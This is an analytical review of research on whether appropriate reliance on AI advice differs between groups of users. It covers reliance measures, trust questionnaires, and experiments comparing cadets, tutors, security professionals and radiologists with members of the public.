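# Does appropriate reliance on AI differ between groups of users, and should evaluations test for it?

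## What appropriate reliance means and how it is measured

Appropriate reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The concept applies when a person gets advice from an AI but makes the final decision, such as a doctor using software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, or a member of the public asking a chatbot a medical question. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, which some studies call automation bias. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, or algorithm aversion.

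Both errors predate modern AI. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which much later work builds on, collected cases from transport and industry. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

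Researchers have since run many experiments on how people use AI advice, mostly with convenience samples, which consist of people who are easy to recruit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used lay people or online crowd workers. These participants often live in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. Their average result may not hold for another user population, meaning a group of users who share a trait that could affect reliance, such as professional training, age or language. Heterogeneity is a difference between groups in the size or direction of an effect, beyond measurement noise. Detecting it in reliance requires a measure that allows a fair comparison between groups, and several common measures do not.

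### Reliance and trust

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

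Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the adviser is the best decision available. Someone else may trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is mistaken.

### Why agreement is not a fault in itself

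The easiest behaviour to record is how often people's final answers match the AI's. Eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report this agreement fraction, and eight report the switch fraction, the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. The weight of advice measures how far a person moves a numerical estimate towards the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes the switch fraction and the weight of advice as descriptions of reliance, which do not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

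High agreement can come from skill alone. Suppose a user and an AI each answer 95% of two-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Their answers will match on about 90% of the questions (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905) before the user has seen any advice. An expert who ignored the AI would therefore appear to rely on it heavily if reliance were measured by agreement.

Real deference can also be correct. Schemmer and colleagues cite an example from earlier automation research in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. That person gets the best results by always following the machine.

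### First answer, advice, final answer

To tell whether a person followed an AI's advice or already agreed with it, an experimenter has to know what the person would have answered without help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore borrowed a three-step design from research on human advisers. They recruited 200 people on the online platform Prolific and asked them to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with a small bonus for each right decision. For each of 16 reviews, participants first read the plain text, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. Then half of them saw only the AI's answer, while the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. Finally, participants kept or changed their first answer. They received no feedback during the 16 reviews.

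Each of the three steps can turn out right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first answer and the AI's advice are the same. If the person then keeps the answer, no observer can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed, "reliance" hardly describes what happened. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction. The remaining four sequences yield two ratios:

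Relative AI reliance = (cases where the first answer was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases where the first answer was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept their answer) ÷ (all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong)

Both measures range from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would have distinguished good advice from bad every time. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical limit, because some of an AI's errors are random and nobody could recognise them.

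Participants who saw no highlighting scored 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance, which means that they switched to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28%. These rates are nearly equal, so the higher score may reflect only a reluctance to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, the gap was wider, at 39% for right advice and 31% for wrong advice, but the rise from 30% to 39% was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). A simple check is to add the two ratios and subtract 1, which gives zero for someone who switches without regard to whether the AI is right, however often they switch.

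In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Having to answer first may make people think harder than they would in ordinary use, where the AI's suggestion is often on the screen from the start. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that compared answering first with seeing the suggestion from the start. Online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and their accuracy and error rates did not clearly differ between the two arrangements. This offers some reassurance, but the experiment tested only one task.

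### Two groups with the same scores

Two groups can score the same on both ratios and still need opposite advice about how much to rely on the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions, and its errors are independent of the users' errors. Without the AI, group A gets 60 right and group B gets 90. When the AI disagrees with them, members of both groups switch to its answer half the time, whether or not it is right.

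Group A starts with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The AI is right on 32 of the 40 questions the group got wrong, and it contradicts 12 of the group's 60 right answers. If the group switches to the AI's answer in half of the disagreements, it gains 16 right answers and loses 6, so its score rises from 60 to 70. Group B starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The AI is right on 8 of the 10 and contradicts 18 of the 90. Switching at the same rate, group B gains 4 right answers and loses 9, so its score falls from 90 to 85.

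| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 60 | 90 |
| First answer wrong, AI right | 32 | 8 |
| First answer right, AI wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Relative AI reliance | 16 ÷ 32 = 0.5 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 | 9 ÷ 18 = 0.5 |
| Right after advice | 70 | 85 |
| Final answer same as the AI's | 78 | 87 |
| Final answer same as the AI's, on its 20 errors | 14 | 11 |

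The individual counts depend on the assumption that errors are independent, but the totals of 70 and 85 do not. The number of answers a user could gain by switching, minus the number they could lose, equals the AI's score minus the user's own. A user who switches blindly in half of their disagreements therefore ends up halfway between the two scores.

Group A would have reached 80 by always following the AI, and group B would have kept its 90 by never switching. Guo and colleagues have a definition that picks up this difference. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

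reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information, and it maximises the expected payoff. A person who relies on the AI more than this over-relies, and a person who relies on it less under-relies. These terms usually describe wrongly accepting or rejecting a single piece of advice, but here they describe a whole pattern of choices. If the questions offer no other clue to when the AI is wrong, the appropriate level is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Both groups have a reliance level of 0.5, so A under-relies and B over-relies.

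Other measures give different results on the same data. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already reached that answer alone. By that count, group A over-relies on 14 of the AI's 20 errors and group B on 11, so group A appears to over-rely more, although it is the group that ought to follow the AI more. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that no acceptance rate has become an agreed norm, and they list several tests for excessive reliance. Under one test, people rely too much if they accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. The AI is right 80 times, so group B, with 87 matches, relies too much and group A, with 78, does not. Under another, people rely too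 much if they switch more readily to wrong advice than to right advice, which neither group does. A reported difference in "over-reliance" between two populations may therefore result from the choice of measure.

The remedy depends on where the loss comes from. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from the best attainable result into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. They applied this split to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this lowered their results only a little. Most of their loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, though it would be sound advice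 for group B.

### Skill, accuracy and the cost of checking

In the example, the difference comes entirely from the users' own skill. Both groups use the same AI, which gives 80 right answers, and both switch half the time, but this helps group A and harms group B. To break even while still accepting half of the right advice, group B would have to keep its own answer in about 14 of the 18 cases where the AI wrongly contradicts it, a relative self-reliance of 0.78. Group A can benefit from the AI even if it can hardly tell when the AI is wrong.

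The AI's accuracy can also differ between users, for instance when a system handles one dialect worse than another. Suppose the AI were right on only 55 questions for some members of group A, who still get 60 right alone. Switching half the time would now lower their score to 57.5, so without further clues they would do best to keep their own answers. An evaluator who knew only the AI's overall accuracy would tell these users to follow it.

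Appropriate reliance also depends on how much effort checking takes. Group A gets 80 right if it always follows the AI. A thorough check of all 44 disagreements would recover the 12 answers the AI gets wrong and the users had right, or nearly four checks for each answer recovered. Someone who can verify an answer in ten seconds should probably do so. For someone who needs twenty minutes, accepting the occasional error may be reasonable if the stakes are low. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people do weigh effort this way, over-relying less when an error would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they judge the mood of a tweet. Two groups with equal skill and the same AI may therefore rely on it differently and both act sensibly.

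### What trust questionnaires can and cannot replace

Many studies use questionnaires to ask people how much they trust a system, which are easier to run than a three-step experiment. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, trust ratings alone would not have shown the main result. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, while average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it.

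Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, measured trust and behaviour as the quality of advice changed. In a laboratory and online, 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and in a later session with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, worsened in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Self-reported trust fell when the advice worsened and did not recover, but performance with the advice returned to about its earlier level. By the end, the questionnaire and the behaviour therefore supported different conclusions about the same people.

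In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people who reported more trust gained more from right advice (r = 0.38) and suffered more from wrong advice (r = −0.39). Trust thus went with following the AI in general. If one population had a higher average trust score, one could guess that it follows the AI more, but not whether it does so when it should. Peters and Scharlau also instructed some participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instruction reduced over-reliance slightly at most, and these participants benefited less from right advice.

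Comparing trust scores between groups brings a further difficulty. A score is an indirect reading of an attitude, and the questionnaire has to measure the same thing in the same way in each group. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. A simple model of the answer to one question is

answer = a + b × trust + noise

where *a* is the answer a person gives at a baseline level of trust and *b* is how steeply the answer rises as trust rises. The questions must first of all hang together in the same way in each group, so that they reflect the same underlying attitude. If *b* is also equal across groups, researchers can compare how trust relates to something else, such as reliance. A comparison of average scores requires equal values of *a* as well.

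One of Schemmer and colleagues' four trust questions was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." A programmer who thinks software doesn't care about anyone's interests might give this a low score and still use the AI all day. A translation or a local habit of avoiding the ends of a scale can also shift answers. If every answer shifts by half a point in one group, two equally trusting groups will appear to differ by half a point. Ordinary validation doesn't rule out these problems. For example, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) set out to validate a popular trust questionnaire for AI in an online experiment, and predicted that people would give a trustworthy system higher scores than an untrustworthy one. A scale can pass that test in one pool of respondents and still work differently in another.

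Behavioural measures have a milder version of the same problem. Group B's relative AI reliance rests on 8 questions and group A's on 32. The few questions that a skilled group like B gets wrong are likely to be hard ones, on which good advice is also hard to recognise, so equal ratios may not mean that the two groups are equally good at recognising it. The small number also makes group B's figure much noisier, which affects how large a sample an evaluator needs.

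### Why people differ in trust

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, *Trust in automation*, gives the usual account of why some people trust a machine more than others do. It draws on 127 experiments published between 2002 and mid-2013, and sorts the sources of variation into dispositional, situational and learned trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which they have before using a particular system. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state at the time, including their confidence in their own ability. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into trust learned from past experience before first using the system and trust learned during use.

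Differences between groups should follow different patterns depending on which layer they come from. A difference in disposition should appear at the first encounter and across many systems. A difference in learning should change with practice and may vanish once both groups know the system equally well. The situational layer includes self-confidence, so specialists may trust an AI less within their speciality, where they are more confident, than outside it.

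Hoff and Bashir's model describes trust, but whether reliance is appropriate also depends on the user's skill, the AI's accuracy and the consequences of relying on it or not. Groups A and B could match in all three layers of trust while one relies on the AI too much and the other too little. The experiments behind the model also predate chatbots built on large language models, whose users can ask for reasons, argue with an answer or rephrase the question until they get a different one.

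## Trained professionals compared with members of the public

People who oversee AI in armed forces, schools and hospitals usually have training that participants in most reliance experiments lack. This training could help them notice wrong advice, but it could also make them so confident that they reject correct advice. To find out, researchers have to give professionals and members of the public the same task with the same AI, and few have done so.

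### Aircraft identification in nine countries

One comparison began as a study of the public alone, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which asked 9,000 adults to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. The participants were surveyed in 2022, in equal numbers from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They learned to look at the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail, and practised on five images with feedback and no time limit. They then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

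Participants gave a first answer, then usually saw an opinion from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right. The advice was therefore right about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

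Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would overestimate both the AI and their own understanding of it, and people who know a lot would rely on it to about the right degree. They scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. In their statistical model, the chance that a person changed their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of this index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top.

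Horowitz and Kahn describe the middle of this curve as automation bias, but they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The curve therefore shows who relied on the AI most, but not who relied on it wrongly. The people at the peak were also not especially ignorant, since in a simple plot of the data, switching was highest near the average score of 0.22. There is also little data at the upper end of the curve. The model's coefficients give 16% at an index score of 1, but no participant scored above about 0.9, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

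A smaller analysis by Horowitz and Kahn comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. Among participants who had done badly in practice, they measured how often switching to the AI's answer was an improvement. The share rose from about 50% among people with little background in AI to nearly 70% among those with the most. Someone who guesses first and then switches at random would score 50% when half the advice is right, so knowledge of AI was associated with better choices in this group.

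Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of a public sample by arguing that junior personnel would do this kind of identification and that there was no reason to expect them to perform differently from the public. They also cited research in which experts' decisions were little better than other people's. Three years after the survey, they tested their assumption that such personnel would perform like the public.

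### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age was about 22 in both groups. They could not predict from theory which group would do better, so they stated two opposite hypotheses: officers who expect to fight at high speed might rely too heavily on machines, or their education in military technology might make them more careful.

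Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance using only the five easier images, on which participants could check the AI's advice by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer given by the AI in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. After a regression adjusted for background in AI, attitude to AI, practice score, age and sex, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. These rates are about twice as high because they use a different denominator, not because of the adjustment.

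| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier images with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (about half) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted rate, trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Each participant saw five easier images and had a four-in-nine chance of AI advice on each, which would produce about 524 trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to this, so they must include trials on which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The regression left those trials out. Halving the denominators raises the raw rates to 7.8% and 18.0%, and the adjustment then changes them very little. These higher rates are more useful because they measure how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. The cadets'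 rate is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1% does not overlap the public's interval of 15.0% to 21.3%.

Kahn and colleagues also report nearly equal under-reliance, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These percentages have the same mixed denominator, and the cadets' figure must also include many trials in which they already had the right answer and kept it. The figure represents 229 trials, and the AI can have given cadets correct advice on only about 258. If all 229 were refusals to correct a mistake, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong on nearly 90% of the easier images, although they got 77% right in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

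Both groups changed their answer on only about one in ten of the trials with right advice, but the cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct. If practice scores are a fair guide, 23% of the cadets' first answers and 48% of the public's were wrong. Similar rates of switching would then mean that cadets accepted a correction about twice as often when they needed one. This is only an inference without the first answers from these trials, and the practice images were easier. But the totals are not enough to show that the two groups under-relied equally. The cadets may have been better at using right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice.

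### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions made cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. Defense One covered the study under a less cautious headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. All the cadets had been through West Point's programme, and nobody took the test both before and after it. The experiment therefore compared two groups that differ in many ways besides training.

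The two groups differed most in how well they did the task itself. The public scored 52% in practice, when guessing between the two possible answers, friend or enemy, would produce 50%. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.25, close to the 0.22 that pure guessing on five questions would produce. It seems that many of these respondents either could not tell the aircraft apart or did not try.

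Following an AI that is right half the time doesn't make someone who is guessing less accurate on average, but it would make a cadet who is right 77% of the time much less accurate. Someone who is guessing also has a good reason to follow an AI described as extensively tested. The cadets' lower rate of switching could therefore come from their skill at recognising aircraft or the effort they put in, rather than any special understanding of AI. The regression adjusted for practice scores, which did not predict over-reliance. But those scores were based on five questions that much of the public answered at chance, so they barely measure skill, and adjusting for them can't remove a real difference in skill between the groups.

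The explanation closest to Kahn and colleagues' own is that the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background and the public 0.25, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that cadets were further along the curve towards good judgement. Where the cadets stood on that curve is unclear. Switching peaks near 0.22 in Horowitz and Kahn's simple plot, which would put the average cadet well past the peak, but at about 0.42 in their regression, which would put the average cadet at the peak. The later study also weighted the parts of the index differently, so any placement is approximate. The West Point regression is a more direct test, and in it AI background did not predict over-reliance. That regression tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a rise and fall, but it does not support the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

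The groups also differed in survey year and country. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time ChatGPT and similar chatbots had been available for more than two years. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They nonetheless attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the later date. Neither group was surveyed in both years, so no analysis could separate the effect of the year from that of West Point. The regression could have adjusted for country, since the public sample included Americans, but it did not. If the 702 members of the public were spread evenly over the nine countries, only about 78 were American, too few for a precise comparison.

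One result does fit the training explanation. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Among the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. West Point says it teaches cadets to match their confidence in a system to its demonstrated accuracy, and this looks like an example. Cadets may also have read the description while many members of the public skipped it. Cadets switched about as often when the adviser was an AI (6.5%) as when it was a human analyst (6.1%), so their caution extended to advice in general.

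Outside experiments, trained crews have relied on automation both too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003, which killed three people, in which Patriot missile units acted on faulty identifications. The units' usual practice favoured the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the opposite failure on the USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Kahn and colleagues examined accidents in air defence, aviation and driving, and concluded that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

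### Tutors who resist good advice too

A comparison from education has a cleaner design because both groups used the same AI under the same conditions. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific. All participants first completed a short lesson on praising students, which recommends praising effort on a specific task over a generic "good job". They then judged whether tutors' messages to students met that standard. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had settled the correct answers beforehand.

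Each participant judged 20 messages without AI and 20 with each of four AI interfaces. One interface showed only the AI's verdict. The others added written reasons, highlighting in the message, or both. The verdicts came from GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues chose the messages so that it was right on 16 of every 20. Participants saw the AI's verdict from the start and gave no first answer of their own, so nobody can calculate the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues use. Chen and colleagues instead counted errors on messages the AI got wrong as over-reliance and errors on messages it got right as under-reliance.

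When shown only the AI's verdict, tutors were wrong on 66.0% of the questions that the AI got wrong, and Prolific participants on 75.5%. These figures overstate the AI's influence, because without it the tutors were still wrong on 51.6% of these questions and the Prolific participants on 53.6%. The AI therefore added 14.4 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 21.9 points to the Prolific participants' rate.

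| | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors where the AI is wrong** | | |
| Without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| With the AI's verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Change, in percentage points | +14.4 | +21.9 |
| **Errors where the AI is right** | | |
| Without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| With the AI's verdict | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Change, in percentage points | −4.5 | −8.9 |
| **All questions answered correctly** | | |
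| Without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| With the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The AI misled the tutors less, but it also helped them less. Its right verdicts removed about 18% of the errors that tutors made alone (4.5 ÷ 25.1) and 40% of the errors that Prolific participants made alone (8.9 ÷ 22.3). Its wrong verdicts removed about 30% of the correct answers that tutors would have given alone (14.4 ÷ 48.4) and 47% of those that Prolific participants would have given (21.9 ÷ 46.4). Neither group was more responsive to right verdicts than to wrong ones. The tutors gave the AI's verdicts less weight, but they don't seem to have been better at recognising its mistakes.

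The tutors' resistance to the AI was a disadvantage on this task. The AI was right 80% of the time and both groups about 70% of the time, so either group would have done better by always following it. Across all five conditions, the tutors averaged 71.2% and the Prolific participants 74.7%. If the AI had been right only 60% of the time, the tutors' resistance would probably have helped them.

The size of the difference between the groups is uncertain. The AI added 7.5 percentage points more errors for the Prolific participants than for the tutors, but each person saw only four wrong verdicts per interface. Chen and colleagues did not test this difference. A rough calculation from their standard deviations, which treats a person's scores with and without AI as unrelated, gives a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could account for the difference. They tested whether the AI improved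 one group's accuracy more than the other's and found no significant difference (p = 0.34). Averaged over the four interfaces, the AI added more error for Prolific participants (26 points) than for tutors (18 points) on the questions it got wrong.

The difference between the groups also depended on the interface. When the AI's verdict came with written reasons but no highlighting, the tutors' error rate on its wrong verdicts rose from 66.0% to 75.0%, close to the Prolific participants' 79.7%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. An evaluator who tested only the verdict without reasons might therefore underestimate how often tutors would follow wrong advice from a product that gives reasons.

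The tutors used the AI's advice less than the Prolific participants did. Chen and colleagues call the tutors experts and suggest that they were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but did not measure either attitude. The tutors differed from the Prolific participants in their job and training, but were no more accurate without AI. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39.

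Teachers sometimes defer more to an AI than to a colleague. In an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, described in August 2026 in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed each teacher a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, and told some that a colleague had assigned it and others that an AI had. Teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often whether they thought the grade came from a colleague or an AI, but they were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. Those who described themselves as confident with technology were among the least likely to correct it. The experiment had no lay group, so it can't show whether teachers defer more or less than other people. But it is evidence against assuming that professional experience and technical confidence together make someone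 a reliable check on an AI.

### Experts who discount all advice

People suspected that experts reject machine advice long before modern AI. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that simple statistical formulas often predicted outcomes better than clinicians did, and the clinicians did not believe him. Logg, Minson and Moore tested this suspicion in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) with 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, and 301 people from Amazon's online labour platform Mechanical Turk.

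Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts about events in 2016 and 2017: sales of Tesla cars, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and the start of Britain's formal withdrawal from the European Union. After answering each question, they saw a piece of advice and could revise their answer. Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice for a given question, but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

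The lay participants moved further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals moved little in either case, and less than the 30% or so typical in research on advice. They were therefore reluctant to take advice in general, rather than averse to algorithms in particular. Like the cadets, they changed their answers less than the public did, whether the adviser was a person or a machine. An evaluator who saw only the professionals' response to an AI could mistake this general reluctance for distrust of AI.

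Logg and colleagues conclude that this reluctance made the professionals less accurate than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the reluctance. The researchers scored forecasts on a scale from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on sanctions, where it gave a 12% chance to an event that happened two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, while a person who answered "50%" to every question would have scored 0.50. Three events, one of which the advice got badly wrong, are too few to show whether following advice improves accuracy, however many people forecast them.

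Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the two samples also differed in more than expertise. All but three of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay sample, and the professionals were seven years older on average. The advice attributed to an "algorithm" was an average of human estimates. Unlike a chatbot's advice, it came without reasons, and participants could not ask questions about it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how experts treat advice than of how they would treat a current AI system.

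### What a public sample can stand for

The reports of about half of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review state that using lay participants limits the conclusions. The comparisons with professionals suggest which conclusions are least likely to hold for professionals.

A public sample can reveal that a hazard exists. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, wrong verdicts from the AI led both groups into errors they would not have made alone, and testing only the Prolific participants would have been enough to reveal the problem. A public sample is also a reasonable first test of an interface if the fault affects nearly everyone, such as a warning that nobody notices.

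Results from the public are a poor guide to how often professionals will make a given error. In the aircraft task, the public's adjusted rate would lead an armed force to expect its officers to accept about 18 of every 100 wrong recommendations, but cadets accepted about 8. Although the cadets and the tutors both followed wrong advice less than the public did, two comparisons are weak evidence that the public's rate is a safe upper limit, and the tutors' advantage shrank when the AI gave explanations. An upper limit on over-reliance also wouldn't measure under-reliance. With the AI's verdict on screen, tutors still got wrong 20.6% of the questions that the AI had answered correctly, compared with 13.4% for the Prolific participants. A school that planned on the public's figure would expect too much benefit from the AI.

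Testing a convenient group of professionals instead of the public solves only part of the problem, because that group may not represent the rest of the profession. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were students in their early twenties, and Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces. Reliance may also change with years of practice within a profession, a possibility researchers have also raised about doctors and about programmers who supervise AI agents.

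The setting may matter as much as the person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. The cadets earned very little course credit for taking part, and nobody was harmed if they misjudged an aircraft. An officer accountable for a real strike may check more carefully, or may find it safer to agree with the system. A short online task without consequences can't show which would happen, whether the participants are professionals or members of the public.

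Such tasks also reduce reliance to whether people keep or change an answer, whereas professionals at work decide what to delegate and how closely to review it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals of varying expertise. The experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while the novices more often delegated, copied the output and checked it only superficially. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished. With only 20 participants, this is tentative evidence that careful oversight reduces how much work people complete, an effect that accuracy scores on short questions would miss.

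An evaluator could use even a small sample of professionals to estimate how often they are right without the AI, which no public sample can show. If professionals reject an AI's advice more often than the public does, the evaluator needs that figure to tell whether they are right to do so.

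## Differences among radiologists using the same AI

People in the same profession can respond very differently to the same AI. An evaluator could account for this by recruiting both juniors and seniors, or both specialists and generalists, but only if seniority or specialty predicts how people use AI advice. In the largest experiment on radiologists, these traits barely predicted who benefited from the AI. Smaller experiments have repeatedly found that junior doctors follow wrong advice more often than senior doctors. Both results can be true, because benefiting from an AI overall is different from resisting its errors.

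### Who gained from AI on chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran the large experiment, and Yu and colleagues analysed the results of 140 of its radiologists in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford, with and without AI. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or a broken rib. The AI showed its probability for each finding but gave no reasons. Of the 140 radiologists, 107 worked for companies that read scans remotely, and each read X-rays from 30 patients with AI and from 30 others without it. The other 33 came from a Vietnamese hospital group, and each read X-rays from the same 60 patients both with and without AI, with two weeks between sessions.

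Yu and colleagues compared each estimate with the average estimate of five experienced chest specialists. The absolute error is the distance between the two, so a radiologist who says 70 when the specialists average 95 has an error of 25 points. The treatment effect is a radiologist's average error without AI minus their average error with it, so a positive effect means the AI helped.

Chance makes people look more different than they are, so Yu and colleagues first pulled each radiologist's estimate towards the average. The resulting effects ranged from −1.295 to +1.440 points, with an average close to zero. A change of one point could move a radiologist a long way up or down the ranking, because errors without AI ranged only from about 6 to 14 points, and half of them fell within a band 2 points wide. The effects are small in absolute terms because most of the 15 findings are rare, and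 radiologists seldom go wrong when a rare finding is absent. On the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.9 to +5.6.

The researchers then tried to predict who would gain more from the AI, using three facts from a survey that 136 of the radiologists completed: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest radiology, and whether they had used AI tools before. They fitted a model to half of the radiologists, used it to sort the other half into those likely to gain less and those likely to gain more, and then swapped the halves. The group expected to gain less gained 0.091 points, and the group expected to gain more gained 0.070. This difference was the opposite of what the model predicted, and it was not statistically significant. None of the three facts predicted the gains on its own either.

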